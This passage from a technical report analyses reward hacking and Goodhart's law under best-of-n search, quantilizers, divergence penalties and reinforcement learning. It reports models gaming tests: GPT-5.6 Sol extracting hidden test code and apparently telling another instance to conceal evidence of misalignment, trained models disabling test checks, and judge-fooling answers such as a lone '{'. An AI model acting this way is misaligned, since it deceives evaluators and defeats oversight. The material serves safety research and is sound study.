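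Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order crossover scale and caution that it is not the exact best number of candidates, which can be far smaller. The probability that a right answer wins depends on the gap between the two maxima relative to their random variation. If x = √(2 log n), the gap is about (μ_c − μ_w) − (σ_w − σ_c) · x and the variation shrinks roughly like 1/x, so the ratio of gap to variation is proportional to x times the gap. That product is largest at half the value of x at which the gap closes. Since log n = x²/2, the logarithm of the best n is only about a quarter of log n*.

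This approximation is crude for small n. The values below are exact for the case where half of all answers are right, the difference in means is 1, and σ_c = 1.

| Difference in spread | n* | Best n | Right answers at best n | Right answers at n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 65% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 260 | about 15 | 71% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 270,000 | about 100 | 78% | 62% |

In the last row, search starts to hurt at less than a thousandth of n*. The damage is gradual, and even at n* the winner is right more often than a random draw. Yano and colleagues report that n* agreed well with the observed peak in their own synthetic tests, but these three cases show that the agreement isn't general. It is safer to treat n* as a sign that a turnover exists than as a limit on how much to search.

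They also turn the estimate into a stopping rule that needs no answer key. The rule fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of right answers. Sampling stops if the other distribution has the wider spread and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*. For the reward model most prone to this failure, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n on the problems where accuracy would otherwise have declined, and it generated fewer answers.

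### Evidence that real errors depend on correctness

Gao, Schulman and Hilton provided the first well-known evidence, which is now mainly of historical interest. In experiments first published in 2022, they found that true value fell when they optimized against small reward models, using a large reward model as the standard of true value. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores in the models they tested, so they attribute the fall to dependence between error and true value. They suggest that a policy optimized for high error may activate features of the proxy that are undesirable by the true standard. They say more research is needed to understand why outputs with large errors have low true value, and they raise the possibility of designing reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences.

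This argument works by elimination and combines results from different reward models. The data of Yano and colleagues bear on premise 3 more directly. Their six reward models scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that answered it, in mathematics, formal proof and programming. If error were independent of correctness, the scores of right and wrong answers would have distributions of the same shape, with the right answers' scores shifted upwards, so any difference in spread violates independence.

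They found that right answers had the higher mean in 89% of cases and that wrong answers frequently had the larger variance, though less often for one of the six reward models. In the other 11%, wrong answers had the higher mean, so under the normal model even two candidates are worse than one.

Yano and colleagues take the larger variance as a sign that reward hacking may be frequent in practice. But very low scores also increase variance, and best-of-n depends only on the upper tail. Wrong answers include gibberish and answers that stop halfway, and a reward model that scores these very low will produce a large variance among wrong answers without giving any of them a high score. The data are therefore good evidence that independence fails, but weaker evidence that it fails in the harmful direction.

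The best evidence that error depends on true value in a harmful way is a case where selection does worse than chance, because that refutes independence whatever the tails look like. This happened on the programming task where Starling did so badly. The reward model Nemotron-340B, nearly fifty times as large as Starling, lost 7.6 percentage points on the same task, and *Whether or Where?* finds that the model's best budget there is a single candidate. On the other four tasks in that collection, however, none of the 13 reward models gave its highest scores to answers that were worse than average. Error in reward models probably does usually depend on true value, but this dependence rarely causes severe harm at these small budgets.

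### Proxies that fail by domain

The dependence discussed so far is statistical, in that errors spread more widely at some values than at others. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made a more basic objection when Thomas and Kwa first published their theorems as forum posts. Kosoy wrote that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that approximates the goal well in the domain for which people chose it may be unrelated to the goal, or even opposed to it, in other domains.

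Kosoy gave two examples. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy humans, but not in a world with many more inanimate copies of humans than actual humans. An expert who reads a proposal for making AI safe will ordinarily judge it soundly, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Kosoy did not expect such errors to behave at all like independent random noise.

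The authors had conceded in the original post that real cases violate independence, but they defended independence to another reader as a reasonable toy assumption. Some properties of a proposal, such as a solution to a known technical problem, raise the judge's rating because they make the proposal better. Others, such as sophisticated vocabulary and an optimistic tone, raise the rating for no good reason. The authors thought a property that produces a very large error, such as a trick that gets the judge to type an enormous number into the rating box, was unlikely to have much effect on true value either way. They also admitted that they had assumed independence partly because it made the proof easier.

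This defence is plausible for vocabulary and tone, which a writer can add to a good proposal as easily as to a bad one. It is much less plausible for exploits, because an exploit usually replaces honest work. A program that recognizes the test cases can pass them without solving the problem, so a large error and a low true value occur together in such programs.

The model of U and V can also represent Kosoy's objection. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a strange domain, where the true value is −10 and the score is 6. The rest come from an ordinary domain, where V is standard normal and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between score and true value is 0.98 across all candidates. The winner's expected true value is 2.4 with 100 candidates and 2.0 with 1,000. With 10,000 it is −4.9, because the search then finds a candidate from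 the strange domain 63% of the time and always selects it.

No error in this example exceeds 17, so the error's tail is light by any standard. The outcome depends on how often the system draws from the strange domain, which is the exploit mass p of premise 5. If Kosoy is right about how proxies fail, the shape of the tail matters less than p.

### Guarantees without independence

One response is to keep the simple distributions and allow correlation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* studies a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The expected value of the goal, given a proxy score above a high threshold m, is approximately

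(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · m.

The paper assumes that the goal varies more than the error (a > b), which guarantees that a + c is positive. The goal then grows without limit. The paper concludes that dependence between the goal and the error does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails.

That conclusion is too broad. In a jointly normal distribution, the error has the same spread at every value of the goal, so the model leaves out the kind of dependence that caused the harm in the examples above, which also had light tails. The result shows only that, under joint normality, selection helps whenever a + c, the covariance between the proxy and the goal, is positive.

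The paper's second example has a heavy-tailed error. The goal G follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error ξ is at least η. The probability that the error exceeds x, for a given value of the goal, is

exp(−G · ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)),

where b is now a number that sets how quickly the tail falls. Large errors are therefore much more common when the goal is near zero. Given a score above m, the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, approximately like (η/m)^(b−1). A larger b means a lighter tail, and here it makes the goal fall faster. With η = 1 and b = 3, candidates that score above 20 have an average goal of about 0.0025, against 1 in the whole population. Lighter tails are therefore not always safer once error depends on value.

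A more general replacement for independence comes from *Whether or Where?*. Let Q(q) be the average true value of candidates at score quantile q, so that Q(0.99) is the average at the 99th percentile. If the draws are independent and the scores continuous, the winner's expected true value is exactly

∫₀¹ Q(q) · n · q^(n−1) dq.

This formula makes no assumption about the error's tail or its relation to V. If Q never falls as the score rises, the winner's expected true value never falls as n rises. The expected true value cannot have more turns than Q, so if Q rises to a peak and then falls, the expected true value either does the same or changes in only one direction. More search is therefore harmless on average if higher-scoring candidates are at least as good on average across the whole range of scores, and a defender of the objection doesn't need to assume independence.

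Developers can check this condition if they can label candidates as good or bad, but only for quantiles that their sample reaches. At n = 64, about half of the weight in the formula already falls on the top 1% of scores. Most tests of reward models report an average over all candidates, which gives little information about that top 1%.

Sometimes a developer knows only how well the score correlates with true value. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from this case and defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, the system's behaviour before optimization. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a fair proxy for short journeys when cars drive as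 usual. An optimized policy raised the average by blocking the on-ramps, which kept the motorway clear but left cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

Their main theorem limits how bad the result can be. It measures the distance between the new distribution P and the base distribution Q by the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1.

Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in expected proxy score and expected true value, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

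ΔV ≥ (1/r) · (ΔU − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

In standard units, the proxy score is r times the true value plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with true value under the base policy. Optimization can raise the expected remainder by at most √χ², so any further gain in the proxy must come from true value.

For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about n/2 when n is large. If scores are normally distributed, the theorem guarantees that expected true value improves when the correlation is at least as high as in this table.

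| Candidates | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 |

Limited search does protect on average here, even without light tails or independence, partly because n is small. But the correlation needed between the proxy and true value rises quickly with n. The guarantee is also conservative. When true value and error are independent normal variables with equal spread, the correlation is 0.71 and best-of-n improves true value at every n, but the theorem stops guaranteeing improvement soon after n = 10.

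The same theorem suggests penalizing χ² divergence instead of KL divergence in RLHF. Suppose the base model gives a particular output once in a billion samples, and the trained model gives it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 100,000. A KL penalty can therefore be too small to prevent a rare, extreme exploit that a χ² penalty would prevent.

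Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a toy grid world, and in RLHF. In all five, optimizing the proxy gave a lower true reward than the base policy when there was no penalty, and a higher one with the best penalty they found. In RLHF, the base policy scored 16.4 and the unpenalized policy 9.2, while the usual KL penalty reached 16.8 and the χ² penalty 16.9. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between repeated KL runs. For insulin dosing and pandemic policy, penalizing changes in the situations reached improved on the base policy, but penalizing changes in individual actions did not, because small changes in each action can add up to very different situations.

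These results use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which a developer normally cannot measure. In the RLHF test, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

A developer using the theorem must also estimate the correlation r from a sample that may not include rare exploits. In the example with the strange domain, 1,000 draws would contain no exploit about 90% of the time. The measured correlation would then be about 0.995 instead of 0.98. The theorem would appear to guarantee improvement for a search of 2,000 candidates, but at the true correlation the guarantee ends below 1,000.

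## Proposals that rarely contain exploits

In the example with the strange domain, a search of 10,000 candidates usually selected an exploit. A search of 100 would select one 1% of the time, because one draw in 10,000 came from that domain. A defender of the objection can therefore give up premises 2 and 3 and rely on premise 5, that the exploit mass p is very small.

The exploit mass depends on the model, the prompt and the score. A model that rarely produces exploits on one kind of task may produce them often on another. The developer must also decide how high an output's score must be, and how low its true value, for it to count as an exploit.

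### A bound that ignores the tails

The winner of a best-of-n search is one of the n candidates, so it can be an exploit only if at least one candidate is. Each candidate is an exploit with probability p, and the probability that at least one of n events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So

Pr(the winner is an exploit) ≤ np.

The same argument works for any single output. If one draw produces output a with probability Q(a), best-of-n returns a with probability at most n · Q(a).

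This proof doesn't use the scores, so the bound holds for heavy-tailed errors, for errors that depend on true value, and even for a score that an adversary designed. The bound also doesn't require independent draws, as long as each draw is an exploit with probability at most p. But if earlier scores guide later proposals, the later draws may be exploits with probability far above p.

If an optimizer draws n candidates independently and each has probability p of being an exploit, the probability that at least one is an exploit is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is also the probability that the winner is an exploit if exploits outscore everything else.

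| Exploit mass | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The protection is strong while n is far below 1/p and mostly gone once n reaches 1/p.

*Whether or Where?* contains a version of this result for averages, which it calls the "invisible tails" lemma. Suppose two scores differ only in how good their top-scoring candidates are: the average true value at each score quantile is the same except in the top fraction δ. If true value has a range of width R, the winner's expected true value under the two scores differs by at most

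R · (1 − (1 − δ)^n) ≤ R · nδ.

The choice of score matters only if the winner is in the top fraction δ, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^n.

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of every output by at most n. If harm is measured as zero or more, the winner's expected harm is therefore at most n times the expected harm of a random draw.

### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a design for an agent with this kind of limit built in. Her "quantilizer" ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, describes such an agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

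The top fraction q of actions has a total probability of q in the base distribution, so choosing only from that fraction multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves formally that no action's probability increases by more than this factor. The expected harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is therefore at most 100 times that of the base distribution, and best-of-100 has the same guarantee.

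Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same limit on expected harm. Best-of-n does slightly worse. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 candidates averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while a random pick from the top 1% averages 2.67. Picking at random from the top 1% also makes an exploit at most 100 times as probable, however many candidates the system draws, whereas keeping the best of a million can make it up to a million times as probable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the random pick to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

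Taylor's guarantee assumes that the score never underrates an action. Carey extends it to scores that underrate actions by at most c. If the average error in the base distribution is at most k, then

E[V] ≥ E[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q,

where both expectations are for the quantilizer's choice. The last term is needed because underrated actions can hide overrated ones in the average. Suppose the score overrates half of all actions by 100 points and underrates the other half by 100. The average error is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may choose only overrated actions. If the score can underrate actions without limit, the guarantee disappears.

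According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor by which selection can raise an exploit's probability compounds with each choice. Suppose an exploit takes six unusual steps, each with a base probability of one in ten, for a total probability of one in a million. Best-of-10 applied to finished solutions returns the exploit with probability at most one in 100,000. But if the system applies best-of-10 at every step and the unusual step always scores highest, it completes the exploit with probability 0.65⁶, or about 8%.

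Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, using recorded human play as the base distribution and ranking it by a flawed score. In the pinball game, for example, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which the true reward penalized. Agents trained only to maximize the flawed score gamed it in all three games, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than they did. But plain imitation of the human players, with no selection, did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation only in the third game, where the agent controls a hopping robot. In the other two, the safety came from the human demonstrations, and selection added nothing. Selection may also have left too little data to learn from, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

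### What clean samples can establish

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes training a model on human text, asking it how a good person would accomplish the task, drawing many answers and returning the best, which is best-of-n with a language model. The post raises the concern that the model may imitate someone who only believes they are good or, with many samples, even a deceptive AI posing as a good expert. One reader replied that such flaws in the training distribution probably matter more than the statistical risk added by selecting from it.

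Another reader pointed out that the guarantee depends on an upper bound on each action's hidden cost, and the author doubted that useful bounds exist. The guarantee needs only a bound on the average cost, but a developer who knows only that exploits are rare can't bound the average. For example, a one-in-a-million draw with a cost of a billion adds 1,000 to the average.

A developer could try to estimate p, the probability that a sample is an exploit, by drawing samples and checking them. If p is 1/m, then m draws contain no exploit about 37% of the time, so m clean samples are weak evidence against a p of 1/m and almost no evidence against a much smaller p. The usual 95% upper limit on p after m clean samples is about 3/m.

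Suppose the developer finds no exploits in 1,000 draws and then runs a search with 1,000 candidates. The test doesn't rule out a 0.3% chance that any given draw is an exploit, and at that rate the search would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. To show with 95% confidence that a search of n candidates selects an exploit with probability at most r, the developer needs about 3n/r clean samples. For n = 1,000 and r = 1%, that is 300,000 samples, or 300 times the number of candidates in the search.

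The developer does not have to inspect all 300,000 samples. Exploits have high scores by definition, so the developer can score every sample automatically and inspect only those near the top. But the inspector must be able to recognize an exploit, and the samples must come from the distribution that the search will use. *Whether or Where?* gives an example of how much the distribution matters. On its programming task, the reward model Eurus-RM-7B scored answers from several language models. The top-scoring eighth of Llama 3 8B's answers were correct 13 percentage points more often than its answers overall, while the top-scoring eighth of Claude 3 Haiku's were correct 13 points less often than its answers overall. A test with Llama's answers would have given a developer false confidence about a search through Claude's.

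### Why a small KL divergence guarantees less

The limits on KL divergence that developers use in RLHF also restrict how far the output distribution can move. But KL divergence averages the log of the probability ratio over the new model's outputs, whereas the factor of n limits the largest ratio. An output can become thousands of times as probable and still add little to the average if it remains uncommon.

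Suppose an exploit makes up one in a million of the original model's outputs, and training raises this to 1% while shrinking all other probabilities in proportion. The KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

Training has made the exploit 10,000 times as common. Best-of-n would need at least 10,000 candidates to do the same, and a search of that size can have a KL divergence of about 8.2 nats, a hundred times that of training. A KL limit of 1 nat would let training raise the exploit's share to 9.5%, and a limit of 10 nats to 76%.

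With heavy tails, the expected reward has no ceiling at all. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original reward distribution is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some distribution has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. Their proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these outputs has a reward of at least t, so together they add roughly c or more to the mean, however high t is. The KL divergence is at most about

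(c/t) · log(1/F̄(t)),

where F̄(t) is the original probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t rises. For example, if F̄(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10, it is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. With the light tail F̄(t) = e^(−t), it is about 10 nats at both thresholds.

Another theorem extends the result to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the reward is light-tailed, limiting KL divergence limits the mean reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The same holds for true value if it is light-tailed. So if the error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, a model can stay very close to the original and get an enormous average score while its true value barely improves.

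The theorem about heavy tails also applies to harm. If the harm done by the original model's outputs is heavy-tailed, expected harm can be arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence is arbitrarily small. Best-of-n, by contrast, can multiply expected harm by at most n, whatever the tail.

These theorems describe what a KL limit permits, and training may not find the worst case. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary RLHF is more likely to drive reward and divergence up together. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. Once exploits score very highly, a model can raise its average score by making them more extreme. To do this without increasing divergence, it must either exploit less often or let its other answers get worse, and worse answers reduce its reward far less than fewer exploits would.

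### Gibberish and plausible shortcuts

An argument about what exploits look like can sometimes show that p is tiny, though sampling can't. When Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that the Starling reward model would score highly, the best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2's chat model. That is one chance in 10^582, about as improbable as a string of random tokens. If a model produced this string 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the chat model would be 13.35 nats and its average reward would rise by only 0.026. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers gives the same divergence, and Kwa and colleagues note that this kind of selection yields far more reward.

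The exploit mass is the total probability of all exploits, including vast numbers of strings like this one. But the combined probability of these strings cannot exceed the chance that the chat model answers in gibberish, which is very small. So Premise 5 is secure for exploits of this kind. It is also plausible for many of the weird extremes in Yudkowsky's argument, if the system's proposals resemble human ones.

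A program that special-cases its tests is much closer to what a model would normally write. It is short and grammatical, and it resembles code that people write in a hurry. The model may also be able to see the tests. No general argument shows that such programs are improbable, so their frequency has to be measured.

The factor of n also limits good outcomes. If one draw is a genuine solution with probability s, a search returns a genuine solution with probability at most ns. For a reasonable chance of success, the developer needs n to be around 1/s, which makes the bound on exploits about p/s. Exploits must therefore be much rarer than solutions. If one draw in 100,000 solves a problem, a search of 100,000 candidates needs an exploit mass below one in 10 million to keep the bound at 1%. Confirming this by sampling would take about 30 million draws without an exploit. *Quantilizers and Generative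 Models* describes the same trade-off, in which a quantilizer is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful than the underlying model.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes proposals for weaker optimization to the intuition that reward hacking takes more optimization pressure to discover than the desired behaviour does, or, in this report's terms, that p is smaller than s. According to the paper, limited optimization is unlikely to be an efficient safeguard, because it restricts all of the agent's planning and execution. The intuition is reasonable for easy tasks, where most attempts succeed honestly. As tasks get harder, s falls, but p need not fall with it, since special-casing a test can be just as easy when the underlying problem is very hard.

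### Cheating in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

Tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol show how common such shortcuts can be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tests consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR (2026) counts as cheating any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

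Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. METR's standard method counts them as failures, which gives an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding them gives 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

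METR reports that Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, but it doesn't give a percentage, so the exploit mass across the whole suite is unknown. METR also says that discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which implies that it had flagged every attempt at those tasks. How high a cheating rate this implies for each task depends on the number of attempts. Six flagged attempts out of six, for example, would put the rate above 60% with 95% confidence. At rates like that, limiting the search doesn't help, because a single draw will usually be an attempt to cheat.

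This is strong evidence against premise 5 for hard coding tasks with automatic tests, but it doesn't carry over directly to other settings. Cheating was most frequent on these tasks, and METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect the rate. An attempt to cheat also isn't an exploit unless it earns a high score. On the other hand, METR could count only the cheating it detected. Sol's proposals also come from an already trained model, and training can make exploits more frequent than they were in the original model.

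A lower rate in a later model would be hard to interpret. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show much less bad behaviour, because they may have learned to evade detection. *Embedded Agency* similarly notes that adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating a measure. The 3/m limit assumes that a model's outputs come from the same distribution in testing and in use, and a model that recognizes tests can violate that assumption however many samples the developer draws.

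## Candidates drawn without feedback from earlier ones

Developers who estimate p by sampling and then multiply it by n assume that p stays the same throughout the search. Premise 4 of the objection, that earlier scores do not influence later draws, guarantees this. A model with frozen weights satisfies the premise when it writes a thousand separate answers to one prompt, so the thousandth answer is as likely to be an exploit as the first. The chance of meeting an exploit is still 1 − (1 − p)^n, so the search takes 1/p draws on average to find one, and about 0.7/p draws for an even chance.

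Near-duplicates among the candidates only make a search weaker. Feedback from scores can make it far stronger.

### A three-step exploit

Suppose an exploit takes three steps, and each attempt gets any given step right with probability 1 in 100. An attempt gets all three right once in a million times, so a system that draws independently needs about a million attempts. Now suppose that the score rises with each completed step and that the system builds on its best attempt so far. It needs about 100 attempts to complete the first step, another 100 for the second and another 100 for the third, or 300 in all. (If every attempt works on all the missing steps at once, the average is about 183.)

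An exploit that needs k steps, each with probability s, takes about 1/s^k attempts to find with independent draws and about k/s with feedback. If s is 1/100, going from three steps to four raises the first number from a million to a hundred million, but the second only from 300 to 400. With a budget of 1,000 attempts, the independent search finds the three-step exploit with probability 0.1%, and the search with feedback finds it with probability 99.7%. A defender of the objection could therefore be right that p is one in a million and n is only a thousand, but wrong about the outcome if the search uses feedback.

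Feedback reduces the number of attempts needed only if the score gives partial credit and the search retains its progress. If the score stays at zero until all three steps are complete, it doesn't distinguish an attempt with two steps done from an attempt with none, so it can't guide the search toward the better one. If every attempt starts from scratch, the search can't build on a promising attempt even when the score identifies one. When either condition fails, the search again takes about a million attempts.

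Partial credit can also lead a search away from an exploit. A program that has tampered with half of its tests may crash and score lower than an honest attempt. A system that builds only on its best attempts will then discard that program, and may be less likely to find the full exploit than a system that draws candidates without feedback. Feedback also helps a system find honest solutions, often more than it helps it find exploits, because developers usually design scores to reward honest progress.

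Feedback can make extremely improbable candidates reachable, as the gibberish string from the previous section shows. No realistic amount of independent sampling would have produced that string, which Kwa and colleagues found for the Starling reward model. Their algorithm could reach it step by step because a reward model scores every string, including the intermediate ones. The final string's score was modest, though, so it was not a good exploit.

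A developer might try to keep attempts independent by running them in parallel and isolating them, but isolation can fail. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. Because these agents communicated, their attempts were not independent draws.

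### Reinforcement learning as a moving proposal distribution

Reinforcement learning retains progress in the model's weights. Several recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. The training program scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. It then adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, and the adjusted model writes the next batch.

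Each update therefore moves the proposal distribution towards whatever scored well. If an exploit takes only one step, such as writing a phrase that fools the grader, the model can learn it without partial credit if it produces the exploit by chance often enough for the updates to reinforce it.

A rough model shows how the exploit's share p then grows. Suppose each rewarded exploit raises log p by about the same amount. The number of rewarded exploits in a batch is proportional to p, so log p grows at a rate c · p, where c depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the advantage. It follows that

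dp/dt = c · p², and so p(t) = p₀ / (1 − c · p₀ · t).

This formula holds only while exploits are rare. Under it, exploits take off after about 1/(c · p₀) steps, so an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes ten times as long. Growth is faster than exponential. With p₀ = 0.1% and c = 10, the take-off comes at about 100 steps. A developer who checked halfway there, at step 50, would find that the share had only doubled to 0.2%, but it would reach 1% after 90 steps and 10% after 99.

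### Rare exploits during training

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word. Each run had 100 steps with batches of 128.

| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps until half the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
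| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

By step 100, "Tuesday" was in nearly half of the stories, about 300 times its starting frequency. With a fixed proposal distribution, it would have appeared in about 20 of the run's 12,800 stories.

Prime Intellect's experiment cannot support its general conclusion that there is no safe rarity threshold and that rare hacks are merely slow. The rarest planted word started at about one story in 600, which is common compared with many exploits. The three lowest published percentages also match one, two and three hits in 640 stories. If the company measured them that way, the true frequencies could differ severalfold. A planted word is also an unusually easy exploit, because it earns its reward every time and takes no skill.

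Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws that real graders already had. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether each answer matched the reference. Some language-model judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. One judge in the study accepted "{" on 63% of problems.

Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. The product of the two rates is the pattern's contribution to the exploit mass p. Multiplying this product by the 256 answers in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, which they call exposure.

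Only 19 of the model's 174,760 sampled answers, about one in 9,200, naturally fell into any of the 14 patterns. Exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted all 19, and the runs that started from these natural rates showed no exploitation within 300 steps. For the other runs, the researchers raised the rates by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples.

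Exploitation then occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems. Each time, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of the 12. No pattern took hold with an exposure below 1.92, or 0.75% of answers. Above that level, the time until exploitation was almost exactly proportional to one over exposure, as the rough model predicts. (In the words on forest stories the dependence was weaker: "Forgotten" started 25 times as common as "Copper" but was only about four times as fast.)

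These results partly support the objection. The patterns that took hold had first earned between 234 and 804 rewards. At an exposure of 0.03, collecting even 234 would take about 8,000 steps, unless reinforcement sped it up. If exploits are rare enough relative to the length of a training run, the run may end before they take off. But a modest change in the starting model can remove this protection. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and exploitation followed in all six.

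Such examples can also get into the data by accident. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle as a small programming task. A model could solve the puzzle or edit the test or the puzzle itself. They first fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating.

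After this fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, the rate rose to between 80% and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and in the final evaluation Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose its most probable next token. The model had also copied its teacher's method, nearly always disabling the check in the test file. A smaller model that had discovered cheating without demonstrations instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

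In the same study, Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly, without the contaminated examples. Only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzle. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero even after the contaminated fine-tuning. So some models don't find a loophole even when it is within reach and using it is rewarded.

### How one discovery affects other tasks

A search over answers to one prompt can find an exploit only for that prompt. Training uses the same weights for every prompt, so a reward earned on one problem can change the answers the model generates for the next.

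In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) examined 325 training runs on programming problems, most of which let a model pass by supplying its own version of the test function. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers exploit the loophole. Their simulator assigns each problem its own probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. When a simulated model earns a reward for an exploit on one problem, the probabilities on the other problems shift too.

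The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs to predict five others under the same plan gave a larger average error of 23.5%. Chance evidently has a large effect on onset, as one would expect if a few lucky early discoveries change the rest of a run.

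The effect of problem order is better evidence of feedback than the simulator's accuracy is. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings of the same problems, then trained real models on them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. If the proposal distribution were fixed, the order of the problems could not change the expected number of exploits in a full pass through them. Order matters because what a model learns on early problems affects its attempts at later ones.

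They also found that a higher exploit rate before training did not always mean an earlier onset, so the starting value of p does not fully predict onset, even when a developer measures it accurately. Drawing more answers per problem could make onset earlier. Training on easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orderings. The researchers suggest that this ordering leaves until late in training the hard problems, on which exploits compete with few correct answers.

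Competition mattered in the experiments with flawed judges too. On easy problems, none of the patterns took hold, even at exposures up to 9.4. In a group of 8 answers of which the judge accepts a fraction q, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

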